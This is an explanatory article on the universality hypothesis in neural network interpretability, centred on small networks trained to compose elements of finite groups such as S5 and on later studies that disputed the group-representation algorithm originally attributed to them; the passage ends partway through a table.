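# A Toy Model of Universality: testing whether neural networks learn the same features and circuits

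## The universality hypothesis and the group task chosen to test it

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph. A circuit is a set of features that perform a computation together, along with the weights (adjustable numbers) that connect them. The hypothesis matters most in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it runs. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) ran a controlled test of the hypothesis by training many small networks to multiply elements of finite groups and working out what each had learned. They reported a single shared algorithm whose parts varied from one training run to the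 next. Other researchers later disputed their account of that algorithm.

### Evidence from image networks

Before the universality hypothesis had its name, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks that perform equally well also learn the same features. By "convergent learning" they meant that several networks learn features that match one by one, or groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. They trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, that differed only in their random initial weights. The four networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues then looked for the unit in another whose activity across the test images correlated with it best.

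Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, but others had none. The share of units with no match correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Part of the mismatch may come from matching units one to one, since two networks can cover the same small space of features along different axes. This does seem to happen in the first two layers, where a weighted sum of a few units in one network (on average 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second) predicted a unit in the other about as well as a weighted sum of all of them. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features really differed or the fitting had failed.

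In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from features to circuits. The essay introduced the approach behind the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The third of its three "speculative claims" is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." As evidence, Olah and colleagues offered two families of features that they found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different designs. Curve detectors respond to a curved boundary at a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth, blurry content on the other, a useful cue to the boundary between an object in focus and its background.

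They called this evidence "anecdotal", suspected that the hypothesis was likely true, and left open whether a few low-level visual features were typical. They also explained that correlations of the kind Li and colleagues measured cannot settle the matter, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures even though they are different features. Better evidence would come from identifying a feature in several models by what it does, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to neighbouring features in each.

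*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the thread, did some of this work. It located the detectors at similar depths in four networks, between 29% and 33% of the way through, and decomposed the weights feeding into them in several architectures. Each time, the detector consisted of a high-frequency component and a low-frequency component side by side. This is evidence for a shared circuit, but the circuit is short and sits in the early layers, where one would most expect networks to agree.

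Olah and colleagues also wrote that predicting a feature from artificial networks and then finding it in an animal would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported many neurons whose field of view divides in two. One part responds to almost any crop of a preferred texture, and the other responds to one fixed pattern. In about 77% of the neurons they sampled, the texture part preferred the higher frequencies. They note the close parallel with the artificial detectors, but they drew the comparison after the fact, based on resemblance, and a shared feature does not by itself establish a shared circuit.

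### What depends on the answer

Reverse engineering a network takes a lot of work, and researchers have often studied one small model in the hope that what they learn will apply to others. Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality holds in its strongest sense, the field could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues argued that if universality is false, small models might still teach some general principles, but the field would be wasting substantial effort on them and should move to the models of real interest and to automated tools that can handle their size.

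Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same specific features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that there are underlying principles to find, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

Strong universality is easy to refute. Researchers can train two networks with the same architecture and data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. If the networks learn different features, the strong claim fails for that task. Weak universality would fail if some networks solved the task by a method outside the family that the supposed principles describe. This is harder to test, because a loose enough description of the principles will fit any network. The test therefore depends on researchers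 writing down the right algorithm beforehand.

A toy task makes it easier to compare what networks learn. The usual comparison tools, such as canonical correlation analysis and centered kernel alignment, reduce two sets of internal activity to a similarity score. Chughtai and colleagues doubted that such scores measure the right thing, since networks are highly non-linear and may learn similar features in different ways. For group multiplication, a branch of mathematics more than a century old supplies a complete list of candidate features, so researchers can check which ones each trained network uses. However, the toy networks are far from practical models, and Chughtai and colleagues did not examine whether their findings apply to larger networks doing useful work.

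### Groups, representations and characters

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity, written e) must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a regular n-sided polygon onto itself form the cyclic group Cₙ. Combining two rotations means doing one after the other, so their angles add, and C₁₁₃ is the same as addition modulo 113.

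The permutation group S₅ consists of all the ways to rearrange five objects, of which there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The order in which rearrangements are combined matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. Chughtai and colleagues made S₅ their main case partly because, by Cayley's theorem, every finite group has the same structure as a subgroup of some permutation group. In their task, group composition, a network must predict the product ab from the pair (a, b).

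A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. Among the six rotations of a hexagon, those by 0°, 120° and 240° form a subgroup. Multiplying each by the 60° rotation gives the set {60°, 180°, 300°}, a coset of that subgroup. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into equal-sized sets that don't overlap. In a group where order matters, multiplying from the left and from the right can give different sets, called left cosets and right cosets. In S₅, the 60 even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce, form a subgroup called A₅. The 60 odd permutations form its other coset.

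A representation ρ turns this abstract multiplication into matrix multiplication by assigning each group element g an invertible square matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For Cₙ, the obvious choice sends rotation by an angle θ to the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). A representation is faithful if it gives different elements different matrices.

The character χ of a representation is the trace of its matrices, the sum of their diagonal entries. For the rotation matrix this is 2 cos θ, which is largest at the identity, where θ = 0. The character of any representation is also largest at the identity. Multiplying ρ(g) by itself enough times gives the identity matrix, so each eigenvalue of ρ(g) has absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so in d dimensions it can equal d only if all d eigenvalues are 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. If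 χ(abc⁻¹) is used to score each possible answer c, the score is therefore highest at c = ab, and no other answer ties with it if ρ is faithful. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues attribute to their networks, "group composition via representations" or GCR, uses this fact.

Some representations break up into smaller ones. A permutation of five objects is naturally written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that shuffles coordinates. Every such matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so one dimension splits off and a four-dimensional representation remains. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that contains no smaller representation. The four-dimensional remainder is an irrep called the standard representation, and its character is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The character is 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and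 −1 for a permutation that moves all five objects.

S₅ has seven irreps.

| Irrep | What it does | Dimension | Dimension squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | sends every permutation to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | sends even permutations to 1, odd ones to −1 | 1 | 1 |
| standard | shuffles coordinates, with the fixed direction removed | 4 | 16 |
| standard-sign | the standard matrix times the sign | 4 | 16 |
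| 5d-a | a five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 |
| 5d-b | a second five-dimensional irrep | 5 | 25 |
| 6d | a six-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |

The last column adds up to 120, the number of elements in S₅, as a general theorem requires, which confirms that the list is complete. The theorem needs a number system in which the representations split as far as they can, and those of Cₙ don't split fully over the real numbers. Over the reals, C₁₁₃ has one trivial irrep and 56 two-dimensional rotations, whose squared dimensions add up to 225. But each rotation matrix contains only two independent functions, a cosine and a sine, so the total number of independent functions is 1 + 56 × 2 = 113, the number of elements in C₁₁₃.

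The trivial irrep doesn't distinguish between permutations, so a network trained on S₅ has six useful features it could learn. The sign is the least useful of these because it can only narrow the answer to 60 permutations. Each of the other five is faithful and could in principle identify the product by itself.

### The network and its training

The main network is simple, with roughly 142,000 weights. Each input permutation is a one-hot vector, a list of 120 numbers with a 1 in the position for that permutation and 0 everywhere else. This format contains no information about the permutations' structure, so the network has to learn it from how they combine. One matrix, the left embedding, turns a into 256 numbers, and a separate right embedding does the same for b, so the network can treat the two positions differently. A linear layer without bias terms maps the resulting 512 numbers to 128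 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and is the network's only non-linear step. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the neurons' output into 120 scores, called logits, and the permutation with the highest score is the network's answer.

The full multiplication table of S₅ has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of them and kept the rest for testing. They trained for 250,000 epochs, each using all the training data at once, with the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so only weights that help reduce the training loss stay large.

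To compare networks, they repeated the exercise on seven groups: two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups (which add reflections to a polygon's rotations), S₅, S₆ and A₅. On each group they trained this network and a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models, with four random seeds each. They also trained the main network on S₅ with 50 seeds to see how often each irrep appeared.

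These networks grok, which means they first fit their training examples almost perfectly while failing on new ones, and only much later in training learn to get the new ones right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this pattern in *Grokking*, where small transformers had to fill in the blanks of operation tables, including the one for S₅.

In one run by Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97, the network nearly mastered its training data within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do the same on unseen cases. On S₅, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other interventions they tried. A network that succeeds on unseen cases is worth taking apart because it can't have produced those answers by memorizing the training data. Power and colleagues briefly examined a network trained on S₅, plotting its output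 weights in two dimensions. The permutations formed clusters, each of them a coset of a ten-element subgroup or of a relabelled copy of it.

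## What the 2023 experiment found inside the networks

### The algorithm in three steps

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues call GCR replaces the multiplication of group elements with the multiplication of matrices. For an irrep ρ, it has three steps, each in its own part of the network:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
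3. The unembedding scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹).

The correct answer wins because c = ab makes abc⁻¹ the identity, where every character is at its largest.

For example, in C₅, the group of rotations of a regular pentagon, we can number the rotations 0 to 4 and let ρ(x) be the matrix that rotates by 72x degrees. For a = 2 and b = 4, the first step gives rotations by 144° and 288°. Their product rotates by 432°, which is the same as 72°, so it equals ρ(1), as it should because 2 + 4 = 1 modulo 5. The third step rotates back by 72c degrees and takes the trace, so the logit for c is 2cos(2π(a+b−c)/5).

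| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1.62 |

Only the second step needs a non-linearity. In the first step, a one-hot input selects one list of weights from the embedding, so the network can store the entries of ρ(a) in that list. The trace in the third step is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), and its fixed weights are the entries of ρ(c⁻¹), which the unembedding can store.

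A network can also run the procedure for several irreps at once and add up the scores. The correct answer scores highest for every irrep, but the wrong answers that come close differ between irreps, so adding the scores widens the gap. This matters in a large cyclic group such as C₁₁₃, where the best wrong answer scores only 0.003 below the right one with a single rotation irrep.

### Modular addition as a special case

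GCR generalizes an algorithm that *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found in a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network's embeddings held sines and cosines of the inputs at a few frequencies. Its middle layers combined these using the angle-addition identities, and its output weights turned the result into cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) for each frequency k. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits.

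One frequency was not enough to clearly separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the network's five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply, and when they deleted everything except those five, it fell by 70%. Four more networks that differed only in their random seed used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

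The sines and cosines are the entries of rotation matrices, and each frequency from 1 to 56 corresponds to one of the 56 two-dimensional irreps of C₁₁₃. The modular addition algorithm, which had looked specific to that task, was therefore GCR on a cyclic group, and the same method could apply to groups with no notion of frequency.

### How neurons multiply

ReLU neurons add their inputs and cut off negative values, so it is not obvious how they could multiply anything. The sign irrep is the easiest case because its matrices are single numbers. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each either 1 or −1, then four neurons are enough:

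ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(−s+t) = 2st

Exactly one of the four is active for any pair of signs.

| s | t | ReLU(s+t) | ReLU(−s−t) | ReLU(s−t) | ReLU(−s+t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Chughtai and colleagues read this circuit directly from the weights of their main S₅ network. Of its seven sign neurons, four fired when the signs of a and b agreed, and three fired when they differed. The unembedding supplied the minus signs, since its weights from the second set were the negatives of those from the first. The paper prints the sum with four plus signs, which would give 2 for every input. Other runs often had exactly four sign neurons.

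The researchers worked out the multiplication of larger matrices in less detail. They gave a similar four-neuron formula for numbers that are 0, 1 or −1, which covers most entries of their matrices, and supposed that the network combines such products efficiently, perhaps as Strassen's algorithm does. At four neurons per product, multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices entry by entry would take 256 neurons for 64 products, and Strassen's algorithm would take 196 neurons for 49 products. The main network had only 119 neurons for the standard irrep, so it must have had some further shortcut, which the paper does not identify. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, later disputed the matrix multiplication step for every irrep except the sign.

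### Evidence from the main S₅ network

The first check uses only the network's outputs. It compares the logit for each of the 120³ (about 1.7 million) combinations of a, b and c with the character χ(abc⁻¹). The logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard irrep, 0.509 with that of the sign irrep, and zero with the rest. Chughtai and colleagues call an irrep a key representation of a network if this correlation exceeds 0.005, so this network had two. Characters of different irreps are uncorrelated, so the shares of variance they explain can be added, and together these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with an approximation built from the two characters, the test loss fell by 70%.

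The same two irreps, the standard and the sign, appeared in the weights. Each entry of an irrep's matrices gives a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation, and any embedding of S₅ can be written as a combination of the lists from all the irreps. Before training, the standard irrep accounts for about 13% of a random embedding and the sign for less than 1%. After training, they accounted for 93.0% and 6.95%, with nothing measurable left over. The trained embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with sixteen dimensions for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices and one for the sign. The same two irreps accounted for all but about 6% of the unembedding's variance.

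The neurons divided cleanly into seven for the sign irrep, 119 for the standard irrep and two that never fired. In the standard neurons, most of the variance came from the inputs rather than their product: ρ(a) explained 39.6%, ρ(b) 37.1% and ρ(ab) only 11.3%, with 12.1% unexplained. The researchers recovered the standard matrices almost exactly from the ρ(ab) part, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. However, that part already consists of combinations of the matrices' entries, so the recovery shows that all sixteen entries were present but not how the neurons produced them.

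Researchers tested whether the small ρ(ab) part mattered by using ablation, which means deleting part of a network and measuring how the loss changes. The loss is cross-entropy, and guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of about 4.79.

| Change to the neurons' activity | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00000238 |
| remove ρ(ab) for the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
| remove ρ(ab) for the standard irrep | 7.55 |
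| replace the neurons with the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 0.0000007 |

Removing ρ(a), ρ(b) or the unexplained part did not change the loss. Removing the standard component made the network do worse than guessing. Removing the sign component raised the loss almost 400-fold, but the loss stayed very small, as expected if the standard irrep can identify the answer by itself and the sign irrep only makes the network more confident.

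These components also help explain the network's grokking, because the general solution formed well before it showed in the test results. The sign irrep appeared in the logits around epoch 250 and the standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Test loss did not drop suddenly until after epoch 87,000, when weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. Nanda and colleagues had seen the same sequence in modular addition.

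### Logits that the algorithm does not explain

The main network is a favourable case. For each network, Chughtai and colleagues also report the share of the variance in the logits that the characters of the key representations explain. The table below gives the lowest and highest values for their main architecture, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and for the transformers.

| Group | MLPs | Transformers |
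|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈ (cyclic) | 92.7–98.3% | 95.2–98.6% |
| D₅₉ and D₆₁ (dihedral) | 48.7–56.8% | 40.9–67.5% |
| S₅ | 39.1–84.8% | 59.1–73.5% |
| S₆ | 34.5–64.2% | 44.5–65.7% |
| A₅ | 43.9–51.4% | 25.2–63.3% |

GCR predicts the logits very well for cyclic groups, where the order of multiplication makes no difference. For all the other groups, it leaves a large part of the logits unexplained. It explained more than 65% of the logits in only one of the eight MLPs trained on S₅ and S₆.

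Chughtai and colleagues attribute the gap to the architecture. ReLUs can only approximate matrix multiplication, so the neurons also contain leftover terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b). These terms overlap with the directions that encode ρ(ab), so the unembedding picks up some of them along with the product. They suspect that cyclic groups avoid this because sines and cosines have orthogonality properties that other irreps lack. On this view, the low figures are not evidence against GCR, because the extra terms are a by-product of the approximation.

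The ablations give this some support. When the researchers kept only the ρ(ab) terms for the key representations in the S₅ MLPs, the average loss fell from about 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the discarded terms were not helping. On C₁₁₃, where the characters fit the logits much better than on S₅, the same operation raised the average loss from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.007. That is still low, but the discarded terms evidently helped somewhat.

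A harder problem is that the evidence from logits and ablations shows more about what the network computes than how. Any method whose scores rise and fall roughly with the characters would pass the same tests, and for groups other than the cyclic ones, that match can be quite loose. One way to test whether ReLUs cause the unexplained part would be to train networks with neurons that square their input. Chughtai and colleagues note that such neurons can multiply any two numbers exactly, so the unexplained part should shrink if ReLUs are the cause.

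### Results across seeds, groups and architectures

The universality test covered 56 networks, with four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. Chughtai and colleagues judged that all of them used GCR. On average, the key representations explained over 99% of the variance in the MLPs' embeddings for every group, and removing the ρ(ab) terms always did severe damage.

The networks did not all use the same irreps. These are the key representations of the eight S₅ networks, in the order they appeared during training.

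| Seed | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

The results were similar in the 50 additional MLPs trained on S₅. Sign and standard were the most common key representations. Standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b each appeared less often, at about the same rate, and the 6d irrep never appeared. Networks most often had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

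The number of irreps also depended on the architecture. On the two cyclic groups, the MLPs had between 10 and 15 key representations and the transformers between three and five, even though the transformers had more weights.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple irreps, and took dimension as a rough measure of simplicity. On S₅, they expected networks to learn no irreps above four dimensions, since the two four-dimensional irreps are the smallest faithful ones, but the table shows that networks also learned five-dimensional ones. Dimension also fails to explain why standard was more common than standard-sign, since the two have the same dimension and, by their account, standard-sign performs better for a given size of weights. Smaller irreps loosely tended to appear more often and earlier, and on S₅ the sign irrep consistently came first. But one MLP trained on A₅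 learned irreps of dimension five, three, four and three, in that order.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Every network used circuits from the same family, but which ones it learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. They still saw promise in a modified form of the "periodic table" that Olah and colleagues had hoped for. Olah and colleagues imagined looking for each entry in every new model, whereas in the group task the table lists the features that a network might use, and each network uses some of them. The main S₅ network used only two of the six possible entries, so Chughtai and colleagues recommended checking many models before generalizing from one. Even checking 50 networks would not have revealed the 6d irrep. It is in the table because mathematicians had already proved that it exists,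 and most tasks have no such list of possible features.

### How much the variation shows

Chughtai and colleagues counted every difference in irreps as evidence against strong universality. Some of these differences should arguably count for much less than others, though that argument is not in their paper.

Renaming the elements of a group in a way that preserves multiplication does not change the task, and a network with one-hot inputs cannot distinguish the old names from the new. If such a renaming turns one irrep into another, two networks that use those irreps have learned the same thing under different labels.

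In C₁₁₃, this is true of any two frequencies. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every element by some k from 1 to 112 only shuffles the non-zero elements, and it preserves addition, since k(a+b) = ka + kb. A wave of frequency k in the old names is a wave of frequency 1 in the new ones. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this renaming, which it calls remapping, to compare neurons. After remapping, neurons from an MLP and two kinds of transformer, all trained on addition modulo 59, look qualitatively alike. Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that frequencies occur almost equally often among the neurons of networks trained on a generalized form of modular addition. It is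 therefore very weak evidence against strong universality that one network uses frequency 14 and another uses 17.

Renaming can't change the number of frequencies a network has, however, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. The gap between MLPs and transformers is therefore real, though the counts probably exaggerate it. The threshold for a key representation is so low that an irrep can pass it while explaining less than 0.003% of the variance in the logits. Some of the MLPs' frequencies also look like by-products of others. One MLP trained on C₁₁₈ first learned the frequencies 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45, and its other six were the doubles of these (in C₁₁₈, frequency 62 is the same irrep as 118 − 62 = 56). Applying a ReLU to a wave adds multiples of its frequency, so this network may have had six independent features rather than twelve.

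S₅ is different. Every renaming of S₅ that preserves multiplication amounts to renumbering the five objects, which replaces each permutation x with gxg⁻¹ for some fixed g. The trace of ρ(g)ρ(x)ρ(g)⁻¹ equals the trace of ρ(x), so every character stays as it was and no irrep can turn into another. The variation among S₅ networks therefore counts more heavily against strong universality than the variation in frequencies does. (This does not extend to every permutation group. S₆ has unusual renamings that exchange the standard irrep with another five-dimensional one, and in A₅ a renaming exchanges the two three-dimensional irreps.)

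The two pairs of S₅ transformers learned closely related features, because the standard and standard-sign matrices are identical for even permutations and differ only by a factor of −1 for odd ones. The S₅ MLPs differed more. Some learned five-dimensional irreps and others did not, and these irreps have no such simple relation to the standard one.

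## Replications that disputed the algorithm, and why networks differ

### Neurons that detect cosets

Stander and colleagues rebuilt the 2023 setup and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except for the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign irrep. In the coset circuit they propose instead, each neuron checks whether the product ab lies in a particular coset, and the network combines many such checks to produce the answer.

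The sign irrep already works this way. Whether a and b are even or odd determines whether ab is even or odd, so the cosets of A₅ that contain a and b determine which coset contains ab. Apart from the trivial subgroup and S₅ itself, no other subgroup of S₅ has this property. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks instead use two related subgroups, with right cosets of one for a and left cosets of the other for b.

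Their example is a neuron that checks whether ab sends 1 to 5, where a acts first. This happens exactly when a sends 1 to some position and b sends that position to 5. The neuron adds two numbers, one that depends on a and one that depends on b.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from a, if a sends 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from b, if b sends this position to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

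If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 2 to 5, the inputs are 2 and −2, which cancel. If b sends 4 to 5 instead, the inputs add up to 4 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that sends 1 to 5. But if b sends 1 to 5, the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs zero, just as it would for a match. A second neuron with both inputs negated fires in those cases, so both neurons output zero only when ab sends 1 to 5. There are 25 possible facts of the form "i goes to j", and together they identify any permutation.

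To see how common such neurons were, Stander and colleagues compared how much each neuron's inputs varied within cosets with how much they varied overall. Over 99.2% of neurons met a loose standard for concentrating on the cosets of some subgroup, and most met a far stricter one. Removing the neurons that failed the loose standard left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two fell only to 99% and 98%. This is weak evidence, because it removes only one or two neurons from a typical network. A stricter cutoff provides better evidence, since it removed 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network and the median accuracy was still 100%.

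They also made changes to the networks that should help or hurt if their account is right. In the example, the ReLU loses information by treating negative sums like matches. An absolute value would keep that information, because it is zero only when the inputs cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value cut the mean loss from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, even though the networks had never trained with it. Stander and colleagues saw no reason to expect this under GCR.

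### What happened to the evidence for GCR

Stander and colleagues accepted two of the main pieces of evidence for GCR but interpreted them differently. They agreed that the logits correlate with characters, and explained this by coset counting. Suppose a network scores each answer c by the number of the five objects that ab and c send to the same place. That number equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the standard character of abc⁻¹ plus one. A network could therefore produce logits that follow the character exactly without computing a matrix. They also agreed that the weights concentrated on a few irreps matter to performance, as the 2023 ablations had shown, but those weights were the ones that encoded cosets.

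Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the rest. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the embeddings store the matrices of an irrep or that the neurons multiply them. They also found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons for different but related subgroups, even though such neurons often use the same irrep. This suggests that the network groups its neurons by coset and not by irrep.

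Stander and colleagues said they could not explain why each neuron used only one irrep, even though the cosets of most subgroups of S₅ involve several.

### A circuit that combines both accounts

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) argued that both earlier papers had described the neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. Its account is based on what it calls a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes.

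The standard irrep of S₅ has a simple one. Take the five vectors with a single 1 and four 0s, and subtract 1/5 from every entry, which removes the fixed direction. The resulting vectors v₁ to v₅ are evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each permutation shuffles them. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors (or several that add up to one), so it needs 25. All of them share a single direction u, which can be written as five numbers that add up to zero. For any ρ-set, the circuit gives answer c the score

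−Σ (v · ρ(c)w) ReLU(v · ρ(a)u − u · ρ(b)w)

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors v and w in the set.

For the standard irrep, this becomes quite concrete. The neuron for the pair (vᵢ, vⱼ) has three parts:

- Its input from a is the number that u has at the position where a sends i.
- Its input from b is minus the number that u has at the position that b sends to j.
- Its output weight is −4/5 for answers that send i to j and 1/5 for all others.

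With u = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the neuron for the pair (v₁, v₅) is exactly the example neuron of Stander and colleagues.

The correct answer gets the highest score because only wrong answers are penalized. Each output weight can be split into 1/5 for every answer and −1 for the answers that send i to j. The 1/5 part raises all answers equally, so it can be ignored. The −1 part lowers the score of each answer c by the total activity of five neurons, one for each of c's five mappings from i to j. If c = ab, the inputs to each of these neurons cancel, so the penalty is zero. If c is wrong, the five sums of inputs still add up to zero, because every number in u appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But as long as the numbers in u all differ, the sums cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive, and its neuron fires and lowers c's score.

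These scores are not the characters that GCR calls for. When a and b are both the identity, with the same u, the answer that swaps 1 and 2 has a penalty of 2 and the answer that swaps 1 and 5 has a penalty of 8, although the standard character is 2 for both. Across all 120 answers, the character accounts for only about 53% of the variance in this circuit's scores. This calculation appears in neither paper, but it suggests that some of the logits that characters failed to explain in 2023 came from the circuit itself rather than from ReLUs approximating a matrix product badly.

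The formula also accounts for the absolute-value result. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the circuit adds up its neurons, so switching to |x| doubles every score. Doubling the scores roughly squares a very small loss, which would take 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹². This is within a factor of about ten of the loss Stander and colleagues measured.

### Why the two neuron properties belong together

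Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights come from a ρ-set exactly when they use a single irrep and are constant on the cosets of some subgroup with more than one element. The earlier papers had found both of these properties.

Weights from a ρ-set have the form u · ρ(g)v, which combines the entries of a single irrep's matrices. The group elements that leave v fixed form a subgroup H. If h is in H, then ρ(gh)v = ρ(g)v, so the weights are constant on each coset gH.

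The other direction starts with weights that are constant on the cosets of H. Each coset gets its own basis vector. The group permutes these vectors, so they carry a representation, which splits into irreps. If the weights use only one of those irreps, projecting the basis vectors onto its part of the space loses nothing. The group still permutes the projected vectors, so they form a ρ-set.

Neither using a single irrep nor being constant on cosets is enough alone. The standard character uses one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on any coset that contains the identity and another element. The function that equals 1 when a permutation sends 1 to 5, and 0 otherwise, is constant on cosets but mixes the standard and trivial irreps. The theorem does not explain why training produces neurons with both properties.

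### Testing the accounts with compact proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the rival accounts by turning each into a compact proof, a program that takes a network's weights and a description of what each neuron does, and computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A wrong description can only lower that minimum. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes longest, so a proof based on a good explanation should give nearly the same figure in less time.

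For ρ-sets, the program builds a copy of the network that follows the formula exactly. The copy's scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one is the same for every pair of inputs, and one run is enough to measure it. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the copy's. If the gap is larger than that difference for a pair of inputs, the real network must answer that pair correctly.

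They ran this on 100 networks trained on S₅. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input, not counting the time needed to find the description. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The mean guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

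Wu and colleagues warn that an empty guarantee does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program requires choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. The coset account also leaves a lot open, since many sets of input values cancel in the right cases but only some of them make an accurate network. The 0% guarantee is best read as a sign that the account is incomplete.

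The failures of the ρ-set program were more informative. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from the formula, either because u varied from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. For the remaining 55%, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. The share of networks that departed from the formula was similar on S₄ (48%) and much higher on A₅ (78%).

They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on networks trained on C₅₃. Since 53 is prime, C₅₃ has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group, so these networks can't be using coset circuits. The accuracies nevertheless moved in the same directions.

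| Change to the network | S₅ | C₅₃ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
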